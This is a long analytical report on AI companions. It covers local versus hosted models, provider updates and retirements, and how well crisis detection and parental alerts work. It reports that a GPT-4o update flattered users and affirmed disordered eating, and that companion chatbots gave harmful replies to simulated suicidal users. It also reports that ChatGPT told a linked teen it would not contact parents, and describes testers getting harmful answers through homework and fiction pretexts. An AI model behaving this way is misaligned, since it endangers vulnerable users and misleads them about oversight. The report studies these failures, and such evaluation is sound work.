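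A companion running on a user's device may also differ from the models in these tests. Users can alter open weights, and some alterations weaken the refusals and crisis advice that the developer trained into the model. Sometimes this is deliberate, but it can also be a side effect of giving the model a more appealing personality. Aquilina and colleagues cite research in which training a model to be warmer made it more likely to validate false beliefs. People can share altered copies, and someone who downloads one for its personality may not know that it is less likely to suggest a crisis line.

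### The debate over open weights

Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, so the policy debate is mostly about whether developers should release them. Much of that debate concerns marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with hosted chatbots, search engines and older open models.

The man looking for his former colleague may gain little extra information from a local model, because a search engine can also help him find an address. The larger problem is that no provider can notice what he is planning. The added risk to the suicidal woman depends on what she would have done otherwise. A local companion that suggests a crisis line may be an improvement if she would have told nobody, but she has lost a safeguard if she would have used ChatGPT with her sister as a trusted contact.

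Old releases never go away, which is a problem when a new model is judged by the risk it adds to what is already available. Each model may add only a little risk, even if the total is more than people would have accepted at the start. But the fact that old models remain available can also be a reason to release new ones. Llama-3.1-8B will stay on people's computers whatever developers do next, so a new model of the same size with better crisis training could make local companions safer.

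The US government has moved from monitoring open models to promoting them. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden requested a report on open models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president. In July 2024, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged developers to release open models.

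The NTIA report is of limited use for companions because it covered "dual-use" models, which Biden's order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters and posing serious risks to security or public health. An 8-billion-parameter companion on a phone would have fallen outside that definition, even if it responded badly to a suicidal user.

Open weights also help researchers find safety problems. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd and Vaz (2025) recruited 43 therapists and trainees to assess OLMo-2-32b. They found that the model became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of suicide risk, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. Because the model is fully open, other researchers can examine why this happens.

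Follow-up tests are harder with hosted models. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o on their conversations, it endorsed delusions in 36.7% of replies, compared with 85.4% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. They had picked harmful conversations, which would explain some of the gap. But the original service may also have used hidden instructions, memory or a different version of the model, and outsiders can't check. Rein and colleagues had to leave three models out of a follow-up test because their service no longer offered them. A researcher with a downloaded copy of a model can repeat the test years later.

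Independence is another argument for open weights. Cersosimo argues that small models on affordable hardware give more people ownership, privacy and room to experiment. When users own their companion's model, no company can change its character or shut it down, but they also don't receive safety improvements automatically.

A government that wanted safer local companions would have to work through the businesses that distribute them. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face could remove a model or put a warning or age check in front of it. This would discourage casual users, but other sites could host the same file.

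App stores have more influence over phones than over laptops, where people can usually install programs from any website. Apple and Google could, for example, require companion apps on phones to display crisis numbers. They would find it harder to apply such a rule to a general app that runs whatever model the user loads into it.

This makes the original developer especially important. Every copy of the model starts with the crisis advice the developer trained into it, including copies that never pass through an app store. Users can still weaken it, but most probably won't go to the trouble.

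### Who runs companions locally

No one seems to have published a count of people who run companions on their own devices. A local companion can run without sending usage data to anyone. Download figures are a poor substitute because a single copy might serve thousands of people from a company's server or sit unused on a laptop.

The best-known usage data cover hosted models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025, and role-play was one of the most popular uses on the platform.

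OpenRouter sent every request to a model running on a company's server, so none of this was local use. The figures show that people want open-weight models and that many want role-play, but they don't show how many people run the models at home, for role-play or anything else.

Role-play is also broader than companionship. OpenRouter's classifier used the first 1,000 characters of each prompt in a small sample. Its role-play category covered role-playing games, adult content and creative dialogue, so it would have included both a group's fantasy adventure and someone's long-running relationship with a chatbot.

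There is even less evidence about why people run companions locally. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict people's privacy choices, draws on a survey that asked people whether they had a local chatbot, what they used it for and why they didn't rely only on services such as ChatGPT, but the questions covered local chatbots in general. Privacy is an obvious motive for companion users, and some probably want a character that no company can change or conversations that a provider would block. Knowing how common each motive is would be useful, because a user who wants to keep a diary private poses a very different risk from one who is concealing a plan for violence.

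For now, people who set up an open-weight companion themselves are probably more technical than the average companion user. Apps with a built-in model don't require technical skill, so local companions could reach many more people who have never thought about where the model runs, including teenagers.

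## Who controls changes to a companion

Where a companion runs also determines who can change it. A provider can change a hosted companion overnight for all its users, whether or not they agree, while a downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it.

### How companions change

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list many of the changes to ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. In January 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Editing the prompt is quicker than retraining because the model's weights stay the same. That month, OpenAI also accidentally cut the reasoning time for one GPT-5.2 setting, and did not restore it until February 4.

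A provider can also switch the user to a different model. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT might do this in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Someone who had chosen GPT-4o and typed "I don't see the point of tomorrow" could have got a reply from another model. Providers can add filters and age limits, or withdraw a model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that when the company retires a model from ChatGPT, old conversations remain but continue on a newer model.

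Users have more control over changes to built-in local models than to hosted ones, but less than over changes to downloaded ones. They have little say over background updates such as those to Gemini Nano. If an app includes its own model, updates normally come through an app store. Users can usually turn off automatic updates and keep the old version, at least until a new version of the phone's operating system breaks it.

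A downloaded model's weights stay the same as long as the file survives. The companion may still seem different if the user edits its instructions, loses its saved chats or updates the program that runs it, but the user can check all of these. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, found that about 22% of the discussions about models involved a companion's personality drifting even though the model version had not changed. Some of this may be chance or imagination, which users of a hosted service can't easily distinguish from a hidden change to the weights. Someone with a local copy can at least rule out such a change.

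### The flattering GPT-4o

The best argument for central control comes from an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it provided.

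OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the update made the model too flattering. OpenAI trains a model partly by rewarding replies that score well on several measures, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Before launch, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but its test results were good, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

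By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither change required ChatGPT's users to do anything.

If people had been running the flattering version of the model on their own laptops, OpenAI could have published a corrected one and a warning, but each user would have had to hear about the problem and download the replacement. A commentator named Roetzer made this point to Marketing AI Institute at the time. The system prompt would also have been on the user's computer, so OpenAI could only have suggested new wording. Some people would probably have kept the flattering version, since early testers liked it.

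However, anyone who had downloaded the earlier version would never have received the flattery. Central control spread the fault to ChatGPT's users within two days, though it also let OpenAI fix it. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A model built into the phone could have been fixed just as automatically without putting the conversations on a server, although OpenAI would have had less usage data to alert it to the problem.

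### Replika and the case for leaving companions alone

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users now answered, "let's change the subject." Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

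In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used software to classify the mood of 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika's Reddit communities from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. People were posting far more overall, but the negative share also rose, from roughly a quarter to 38%. The researchers found no comparable shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a different Replika update.

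Posts containing phrases associated with mental health problems, such as "I want to die", increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. This is troubling, but the figure counts forum posts, not people who became ill. The mood classifier was also imperfect. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing the companion.

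In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. On a 100-point scale, the users rated losing their Replika at 64, a favourite brand at 47 and a pet at 75. These were committed users, recruited through Replika's official communities with its chief executive's help, so the scores probably overstate how attached casual users are.

On March 24, Replika let people who had joined before February 1 return to their original companions, including erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether this option helps. They asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. They told half the participants that they could go back to the old version. The table shows the participants' average mourning scores out of 100.

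| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Going back helped but did not undo the loss. Offering the option to go back when nothing had changed made people slightly more upset, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

Improving a companion can also hurt its users. In a further experiment with 302 users, mourning scores rose from 13.9 to 21.4 when users imagined a companion with better language skills. The score reached 40.0 when the improved companion could also be in love with more than 600 other people at once. A company that tests only whether its new model is more capable would miss this distress.

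*Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) reports that an earlier Replika update, in December 2020, wiped the history companions had built up with their users, who responded with grief. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites Banks's study of 58 users of Soulmate, another companion service, which shut down. Many of them described a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion elsewhere.

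### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a general assistant, but many people used it as a companion. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched on August 7, 2025. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying users. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone (OpenAI, 2026).

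On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Petitioners also disputed that the figure measured demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and paying users had to keep switching back to it.

Two studies of the protest, known by the hashtag Keep4o, give an idea of what its supporters had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written over nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user had named their companion Rui and insisted that "without the 4o, he's not Rui."

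Lai also found that posts describing the change as "forced" or "imposed" were more likely to talk about users' rights. About 52% did so, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice barely or not at all. Only 31 posts used such language, so this is suggestive at best.

Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by topic, and Wu has not finished checking its accuracy. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship. Among those that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. Only 3.5% called for long-term preservation or a way to run it independently.

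The petitions show a similar gap. By October 2026, 23,930 people had signed one to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT, but only 472 had signed one to release its weights for non-commercial research. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports these figures. Most supporters seem to have wanted continuity, with the same companion in the same app, more than ownership.

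People who tried to recreate their companions through OpenAI's API could not keep using the same model. The API still offered some dated versions of GPT-4o, which a user could connect to another app and give old memories. But the newest of these was from November 2024, and Wu notes that OpenAI never released a dated copy of the later version people had been talking to in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed that later version from the API four days after the retirement. After that, users could only paste their memories into a different model, which produces an imitation of the companion.

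In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 weights of GPT-4o, or at least promise not to delete them. It argued that OpenAI had rated the model a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings don't make a convincing safety case for a companion, because they don't cover flattery or emotional dependence. Families had already sued OpenAI over harm that they blamed on the model. OpenAI had not replied to the coalition by October.

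### Ending companions for safety

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for users under 18 was a safety measure that also ended teenagers' relationships with its chatbots. The company announced the ban on October 29, 2025, after several lawsuits alleging that it had endangered children, and said it would take effect by November 25 (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). Until then, it limited those users to two hours a day, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Character.AI apologised to its teenage users but called the ban "the right thing to do".

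No published study seems to have measured whether teenagers became safer after the ban, were distressed by it, or moved to other chatbots. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, reports that signing up with a false age was easy and that, anecdotally, teenagers were still getting in. A 15-year-old who lies about their age may be worse off than before the ban, because the service now treats them as an adult. The studies of Replika don't answer these questions either, because they surveyed adults and the harms alleged in the lawsuits were more serious than a missing feature.

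Adults in China had a similar experience on July 15, 2026, when at least two platforms withdrew companions that users had created. New national rules on humanlike AI took effect the same day. 冷杉RECORD interviewed more than ten users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026). One had talked to her companion for 673 days. Another, who was dealing with a death in her family, didn't discover that her companion was gone until three days later, when she wanted to talk to it about her loss.

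### Whether permanence is a benefit

A local copy would have prevented the loss for the users in China. A downloaded companion can't become colder because a foreign regulator objected to something, and it will still be available after a funeral. Its user can also try a new model and return to the old one, an option that reduced mourning in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

A user who preserves a companion's personality by keeping a downloaded copy of the model also keeps its faults. A copy downloaded in September 2025 would not have received OpenAI's October training on distress. If a helpline closes, an old model will keep recommending it. The user may even like some of the faults, because warmth and flattery are hard to separate. People who felt that GPT-4o understood them might have rejected a version that contradicted them more often.

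*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. The warning has some merit, but it doesn't justify providers dismissing every complaint. People also grieve for companions that did them no harm, and protesting the loss of one isn't evidence of manipulation.

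Permanence is therefore a clearer benefit for someone whose companion already responds well in a crisis than for someone whose companion encourages a delusion. The person with the delusion may also be less likely to replace their companion.

### Arrangements in between

Providers can make changes less abrupt without giving up control, most simply by giving notice. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' warning before retiring GPT-4o, compared with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until April 3, seven weeks longer than companion users on ordinary accounts. *Disrupted Companionship* cites research in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who ended the relationship themselves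 had more closure, and reported that no platform had deliberately designed a way for companions to end.

Some companies keep old models available or in storage. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, and it let paying users continue using Claude Opus 3 after retiring it in January 2026. Stored weights don't help a grieving user unless the company lets people run them, but they make it possible to restore the model later. OpenAI sells developers access to dated versions that stay fixed for longer than the models in ChatGPT, but these versions also expire. OpenAI was due to retire the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o on October 23, 2026.

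Exportable memories let users take their shared history elsewhere. The Chinese platforms let people copy messages into a separate app only by selecting them by hand. One woman paid to extract 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand characters of key memories and loaded them into another role-play app. The new companion had no sense of time and no longer seemed to have a life of his own, but she was still happy to have him back. Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, published a free export tool three days before the shutdown, and dozens of people reported that it had helped them revive a companion. Another woman had nothing to export because someone else had created the public character she talked to.

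A signed optional update would let the user decide whether to change the companion's model. The developer would publish the new model with a digital signature, and the user's software would check that the file is genuine and unaltered before offering to install it. The old model would stay on the device so the user could return to it. Users of open-weight models such as Gemma can already choose whether to download a new version, but no companion company appears to combine optional updates with a signature, an explanation and an easy way to return to the old model.

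Optional updates would have been a weak remedy for the flattering GPT-4o, because the people who liked it most could have declined them. A developer could partly solve this problem by updating the guard model separately from the companion. Updates would then improve how well the software detects crises without changing the voice the user knows, so the user would have less reason to refuse them.

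## How well provider monitoring works

Someone who moves from a hosted companion to a local one gives up the provider's monitoring. How much protection they lose depends on how often the monitoring catches a real crisis and whether anyone is safer afterwards. Outside groups have recently tested whether ChatGPT's alerts reach parents, with inconsistent results, but nobody seems to have measured whether the alerts save lives.

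### Whether alerts reach parents

In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year, set up four pairs of ChatGPT accounts in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. Each pair linked a supposed 13-year-old's account to a parent's. The researchers waited at least a day, then asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each teenager's account, each in a new conversation. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm.

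Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. The Irish parent later got a second alert, which said that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account. No parent received an alert about eating disorders, which OpenAI's alerts are also supposed to cover.

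The four accounts asked identical questions over the same four days, so the content of the questions can't explain why only two parents got an alert. OpenAI's reviewers may have judged similar cases differently, or the software may never have passed two of them on to reviewers, but nobody outside the company can tell. Four accounts are also far too few to estimate a success rate. With two alerts from four accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 93%.

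The Center also rated 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers (41%) harmful. The researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often claiming that they needed the answer for homework or fiction. This raised the number of tests that produced a harmful answer to 98 (82%). Because the testers were determined, these figures don't show how often an average teenager would get a harmful answer. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the method was used inconsistently across AI products. Such inconsistency would affect comparisons between ChatGPT and its rivals, but it wouldn't explain the two missing alerts.

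The Center announced that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in "almost all cases" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026). It was probably counting individual tests, since there were only three alerts in 120 tests. But a parent who has already received one warning about suicide doesn't need nine more about conversations from the same afternoon, so it is fairer to say that two of the four parents received suicide or self-harm alerts.

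The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran a larger set of tests between July and September 2026. Partway through, on August 18, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. The institute's paper *ChatGPT for Teens* describes more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent, on which testers played four teenagers in crisis. One was a 14-year-old girl who had an abusive father and asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

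The Institute did receive alerts on two accounts that it used for weeks of other testing.

| Test | What the testers sent | Alerts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute: more than a dozen new accounts | Explicit crisis conversations of up to an hour | 0 | None arrived |
| Institute: one account before August 18 | 990 prompts, of which 541 warranted crisis resources | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
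| Institute: one account after August 18 | 450 prompts, of which 251 warranted crisis resources | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |
| Center: four accounts | 120 questions, with follow-ups | 3, to two parents | First alerts within 15 minutes |

The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a single message is. The Center's test casts some doubt on this because two of its accounts triggered alerts almost immediately. How long the accounts had been linked may explain part of the difference. OpenAI told the Institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and then added this to its help pages. Some of the Institute's new accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. The delay also means that a parent who links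 accounts because of an immediate concern may not be warned in time.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the Institute's findings. The figure of two alerts across 450 prompts does make the system look worse than it was, since the prompts all came from one account and many didn't warrant an alert. But the Institute also found that the alerts didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was an hour or three days old. OpenAI also didn't repeat the alerts when the teenager kept discussing suicide or disordered eating.

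Alerts may be getting faster. In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media found they often arrived more than 24 hours late. Specialised services can already be quick. The Youth AI Safety Institute says mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. A phone call is also harder to miss overnight than an email. The Institute reports in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it receives some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says they have no control over its findings.

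None of this helps a teenager whom OpenAI treats as an adult. The Institute registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. The testers also said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI's age-prediction system never switched the accounts to the teenage version.

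Teenagers may also misunderstand who can find out about their conversations. ChatGPT told a tester it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent and alerts were on. On another account, a tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then claimed to be joking. ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries separately from that memory, so deleting the details may not have erased every record.

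### How accurately models detect danger

A missing alert may mean that the software didn't recognise the danger. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) tested how well 20 language models could classify companion conversations. They collected 43,851 snippets that Replika users had posted on Reddit as screenshots, used six smaller models to find those that looked unsafe, and kept 2,123. A human annotator assigned each of these to a category such as sexual behaviour, manipulation, self-harm or no harm.

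Llama-3-8B agreed with the human label only 26% of the time, while GPT-4o agreed about 86% of the time. Overall accuracy doesn't show the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and identifying harm, so the table compares how often four models flagged a harmless conversation with how often they put a harmful one in the right category. The last column is a rough calculation from each model's overall accuracy and its performance on the 465 harmless conversations.

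| Model | Harmless conversations flagged as harmful | Harmful conversations put in the right category |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | 90% | About 97% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | About 89% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 15% | About 81% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 3% | About 41% |

Mistral Medium 3 caught nearly all the harmful conversations, but only because it flagged nearly every conversation. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a phone, rarely raised a false alarm but put fewer than half of the harmful conversations in the right category. A model like Mistral Medium 3 would appeal to a provider that wants to protect users in crisis, but the cost of having people review its flags would make it less attractive.

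Self-harm was one of the harder categories. For 17 of the 20 models, more than a fifth of the conversations labelled as self-harm belonged elsewhere. Manipulation was harder still, and no model's flags for it were right at least 80% of the time. Some false alarms came from role-play, such as a harmless story in which a man drags the user's character away screaming, which some models classified as physical aggression. This is a serious weakness for monitoring AI companions, since many people use them for this kind of story.

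The error rates would probably be lower on ordinary conversations. Ren and colleagues chose conversations that at least four of the six smaller models had flagged, so even the harmless ones looked suspicious. The agreement with the human labels may also be somewhat inflated, because the annotator reconsidered the labels after seeing the models' predictions.

The benchmark also has a different aim from a crisis team, which looks for users who need help. Ren and colleagues were mainly looking for harmful behaviour by the companion. If a user writes "I don't see the point of tomorrow" and the companion replies kindly, the exchange may be harmless by that standard even though the user still needs help.

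### Why most flags can be wrong

When the danger is rare, a detector can be right about almost every user and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Here is an illustrative example with 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are at risk of suicide.

Suppose the detector flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

True flags: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

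False flags: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

Share of flags that are right: 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

About seven out of eight flags are therefore false positives. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false positives to about 999, and about 57% of flags would then be correct. Raising the sensitivity to 100% instead would barely help, because true positives would increase only from 1,350 to 1,500, and about 13% of flags would be correct.

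The example uses a realistic rate of risk. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. If the rate has not changed, about 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

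The 0.15% figure is uncertain because it depends on OpenAI's own detection method. A method with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users even if nobody was at risk, so false positives could account for much of the 0.15%. The figure also leaves out people who only hint at suicide or never mention it, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs.

At ChatGPT's scale, the detector with 99% specificity would produce about 11 million flags a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each one, OpenAI would need more than 23,000 people working 40 hours a week. At 99.9% specificity, it would still need nearly 5,000. OpenAI describes the teams that review its alerts as small, so they can't be reading nearly this many conversations. The company must be setting a higher threshold, filtering the flags with further software, or both.

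Human review can remove many of the false flags. In the original example, suppose reviewers correctly dismiss 95% of the false flags and confirm 90% of the true ones. That leaves 1,215 true cases and about 499 false ones, so 71% of the remaining alerts are correct. But the system now misses 285 of the 1,500 people at risk, because the software doesn't flag some and reviewers wrongly dismiss others.

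This may help explain the missing alerts in the two sets of tests. When OpenAI expanded its parental alerts in July 2026, its *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* ("Introducing parental controls") described them as "designed to be narrow". A narrow system spares families false alarms but also misses some teenagers in danger. OpenAI hasn't published the sensitivity or specificity of any stage, so parents can't know how it has balanced false alarms against missed cases.

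The acceptable number of false positives depends on how the provider responds to a flag. Even at 12%, a flagged user is about 80 times as likely to be at risk as an average one. That is enough reason for a chatbot to ask how the user is feeling or show them a crisis line, but a much weaker reason to send police to their home, because an unwanted visit can itself cause harm.

False flags also accumulate for people who use a companion for a long time. If a detector with 99% specificity checked a user once a week and its mistakes were independent, a user in no danger would have a 41% chance of at least one false flag within a year. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since a crime writer, for example, would trigger the detector repeatedly. In that case, fewer people would be falsely flagged, but some of them would be flagged often.

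### Hosted companions in a crisis

The companies behind Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT can read users' conversations, but their services respond very differently to a suicidal user. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim et al., 2026) compared two companion apps and four general assistants through their public interfaces. The researchers, most of them at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, had a language model play six people in crisis, including a teenager and an elderly widow.

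Each simulated person appeared at two stages, ideation (suicidal thoughts without a plan) and planning (a method or time in mind). The researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked the replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief, discouraging contact with other people or giving instructions. The table shows how often a conversation contained at least five instances.

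| System | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The character presented as a therapist did worst of the three Character.AI characters. People might reasonably expect it to be the safest, and someone in crisis may be especially likely to choose it.

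The companion apps produced more harmful instances when the user had a plan. Replika averaged 6 per conversation at the ideation stage and 18 at the planning stage, while Character.AI's "Best Friend" went from 10.6 to 21.2. The share of GPT-5.5 conversations containing five or more harmful instances fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's share rose from 65% to 100%.

These failures occurred even when chatbots noticed the crisis. Grok recognised the user's risk in 85% of conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm. The companion apps often listened without judging but rarely referred the user to crisis help. Liao and colleagues put the apps' coverage of such referrals at 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported other new research that similarly found chatbots were good at spotting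 distress but frequently failed to direct people to help.

ChatGPT's replies to teenagers have the same weakness. The Youth AI Safety Institute asked psychiatrists to identify prompts that warranted crisis resources, then ran 201 of them before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The share of replies naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and for prompts about suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%. Replies encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model during the same period, so the new teenage settings may not account for all of these changes. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 ADHD questions that didn't call for them.

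Liao and colleagues tested only AI replies, so their results don't show whether a company's staff would have noticed the conversations or contacted anyone afterwards. The results also can't separate the effects of the model's training from those of the app built around it. Using GPT-5.4 as a judge might have favoured OpenAI's own model, though Claude still came out best. Clinicians and other experts checked the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but not GPT-5.4's judgement in every conversation.

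Even so, the gap between Claude and Character.AI is too large to ignore, and both providers have access to their users' messages. That access lets a company make a companion safer, but only if the company uses it well. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for a local model may lose much better crisis replies, while someone who leaves one of the worst companion apps may lose very little, at least in the conversation itself. The study included no local models, so it can't show whether the second person would be better off.

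### What police referrals have achieved

OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. With over 1 billion people using ChatGPT each week, that is roughly one referral for every 5 million weekly users. Without knowing how many users were dangerous, nobody can say whether that rate was too low or too high.

OpenAI gave no comparable figure for an earlier period. Such a figure would help show what happened after the company loosened its referral criteria. Even then, an increase could mean that the software was finding more threats, that more people were making them, or that reviewers were reporting weaker cases. OpenAI also didn't publish how many referrals police considered credible, how many led to an arrest, or how many were mistakes.

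Public reports describe only a few cases, including the arrests of the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported and the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported. The arrests show that police took the threats seriously, but not whether either person would have gone on to hurt someone.

These cases are also a poor sample, because journalists hear about arrests through court records, while a referral that police dismiss may never become public. Missed cases are even harder to count. OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account became public because the user later killed people. If someone discussed an attack with a chatbot and never carried it out, outsiders couldn't know that the provider had missed the conversation.

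The base-rate problem is worse for violence than for suicide because so few people carry out attacks. If one user in a million is planning an attack, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would produce about 1,100 false flags for each real planner it found. Only very careful review can narrow those flags to a reasonable set of police referrals, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how careful its review is.

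### Whether monitoring saves lives

No published study appears to have measured whether an AI provider's alerts or police referrals reduce suicide or violence. OpenAI has tested its models on simulated crises, and outside groups have tested whether alerts arrive. Neither kind of test tracks outcomes for real people.

Social media companies have monitored users for suicide risk for longer, but they haven't established how well it works either. In 2017, Facebook began using AI to find posts that suggested a risk of suicide. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Some of those people may be alive because of it. But the figure has no comparison group, and it doesn't measure how many would have died without a visit, how many weren't in danger, or how many were worse off afterwards.

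Samaritans Radar, which a British charity launched in 2014, was closer to ChatGPT's Trusted Contact. It scanned the tweets of people a user followed and emailed the user when one of them seemed to be struggling. Those people had not agreed to this, and the charity suspended the service after nine days of complaints. It ran too briefly to show whether the emails helped anyone.

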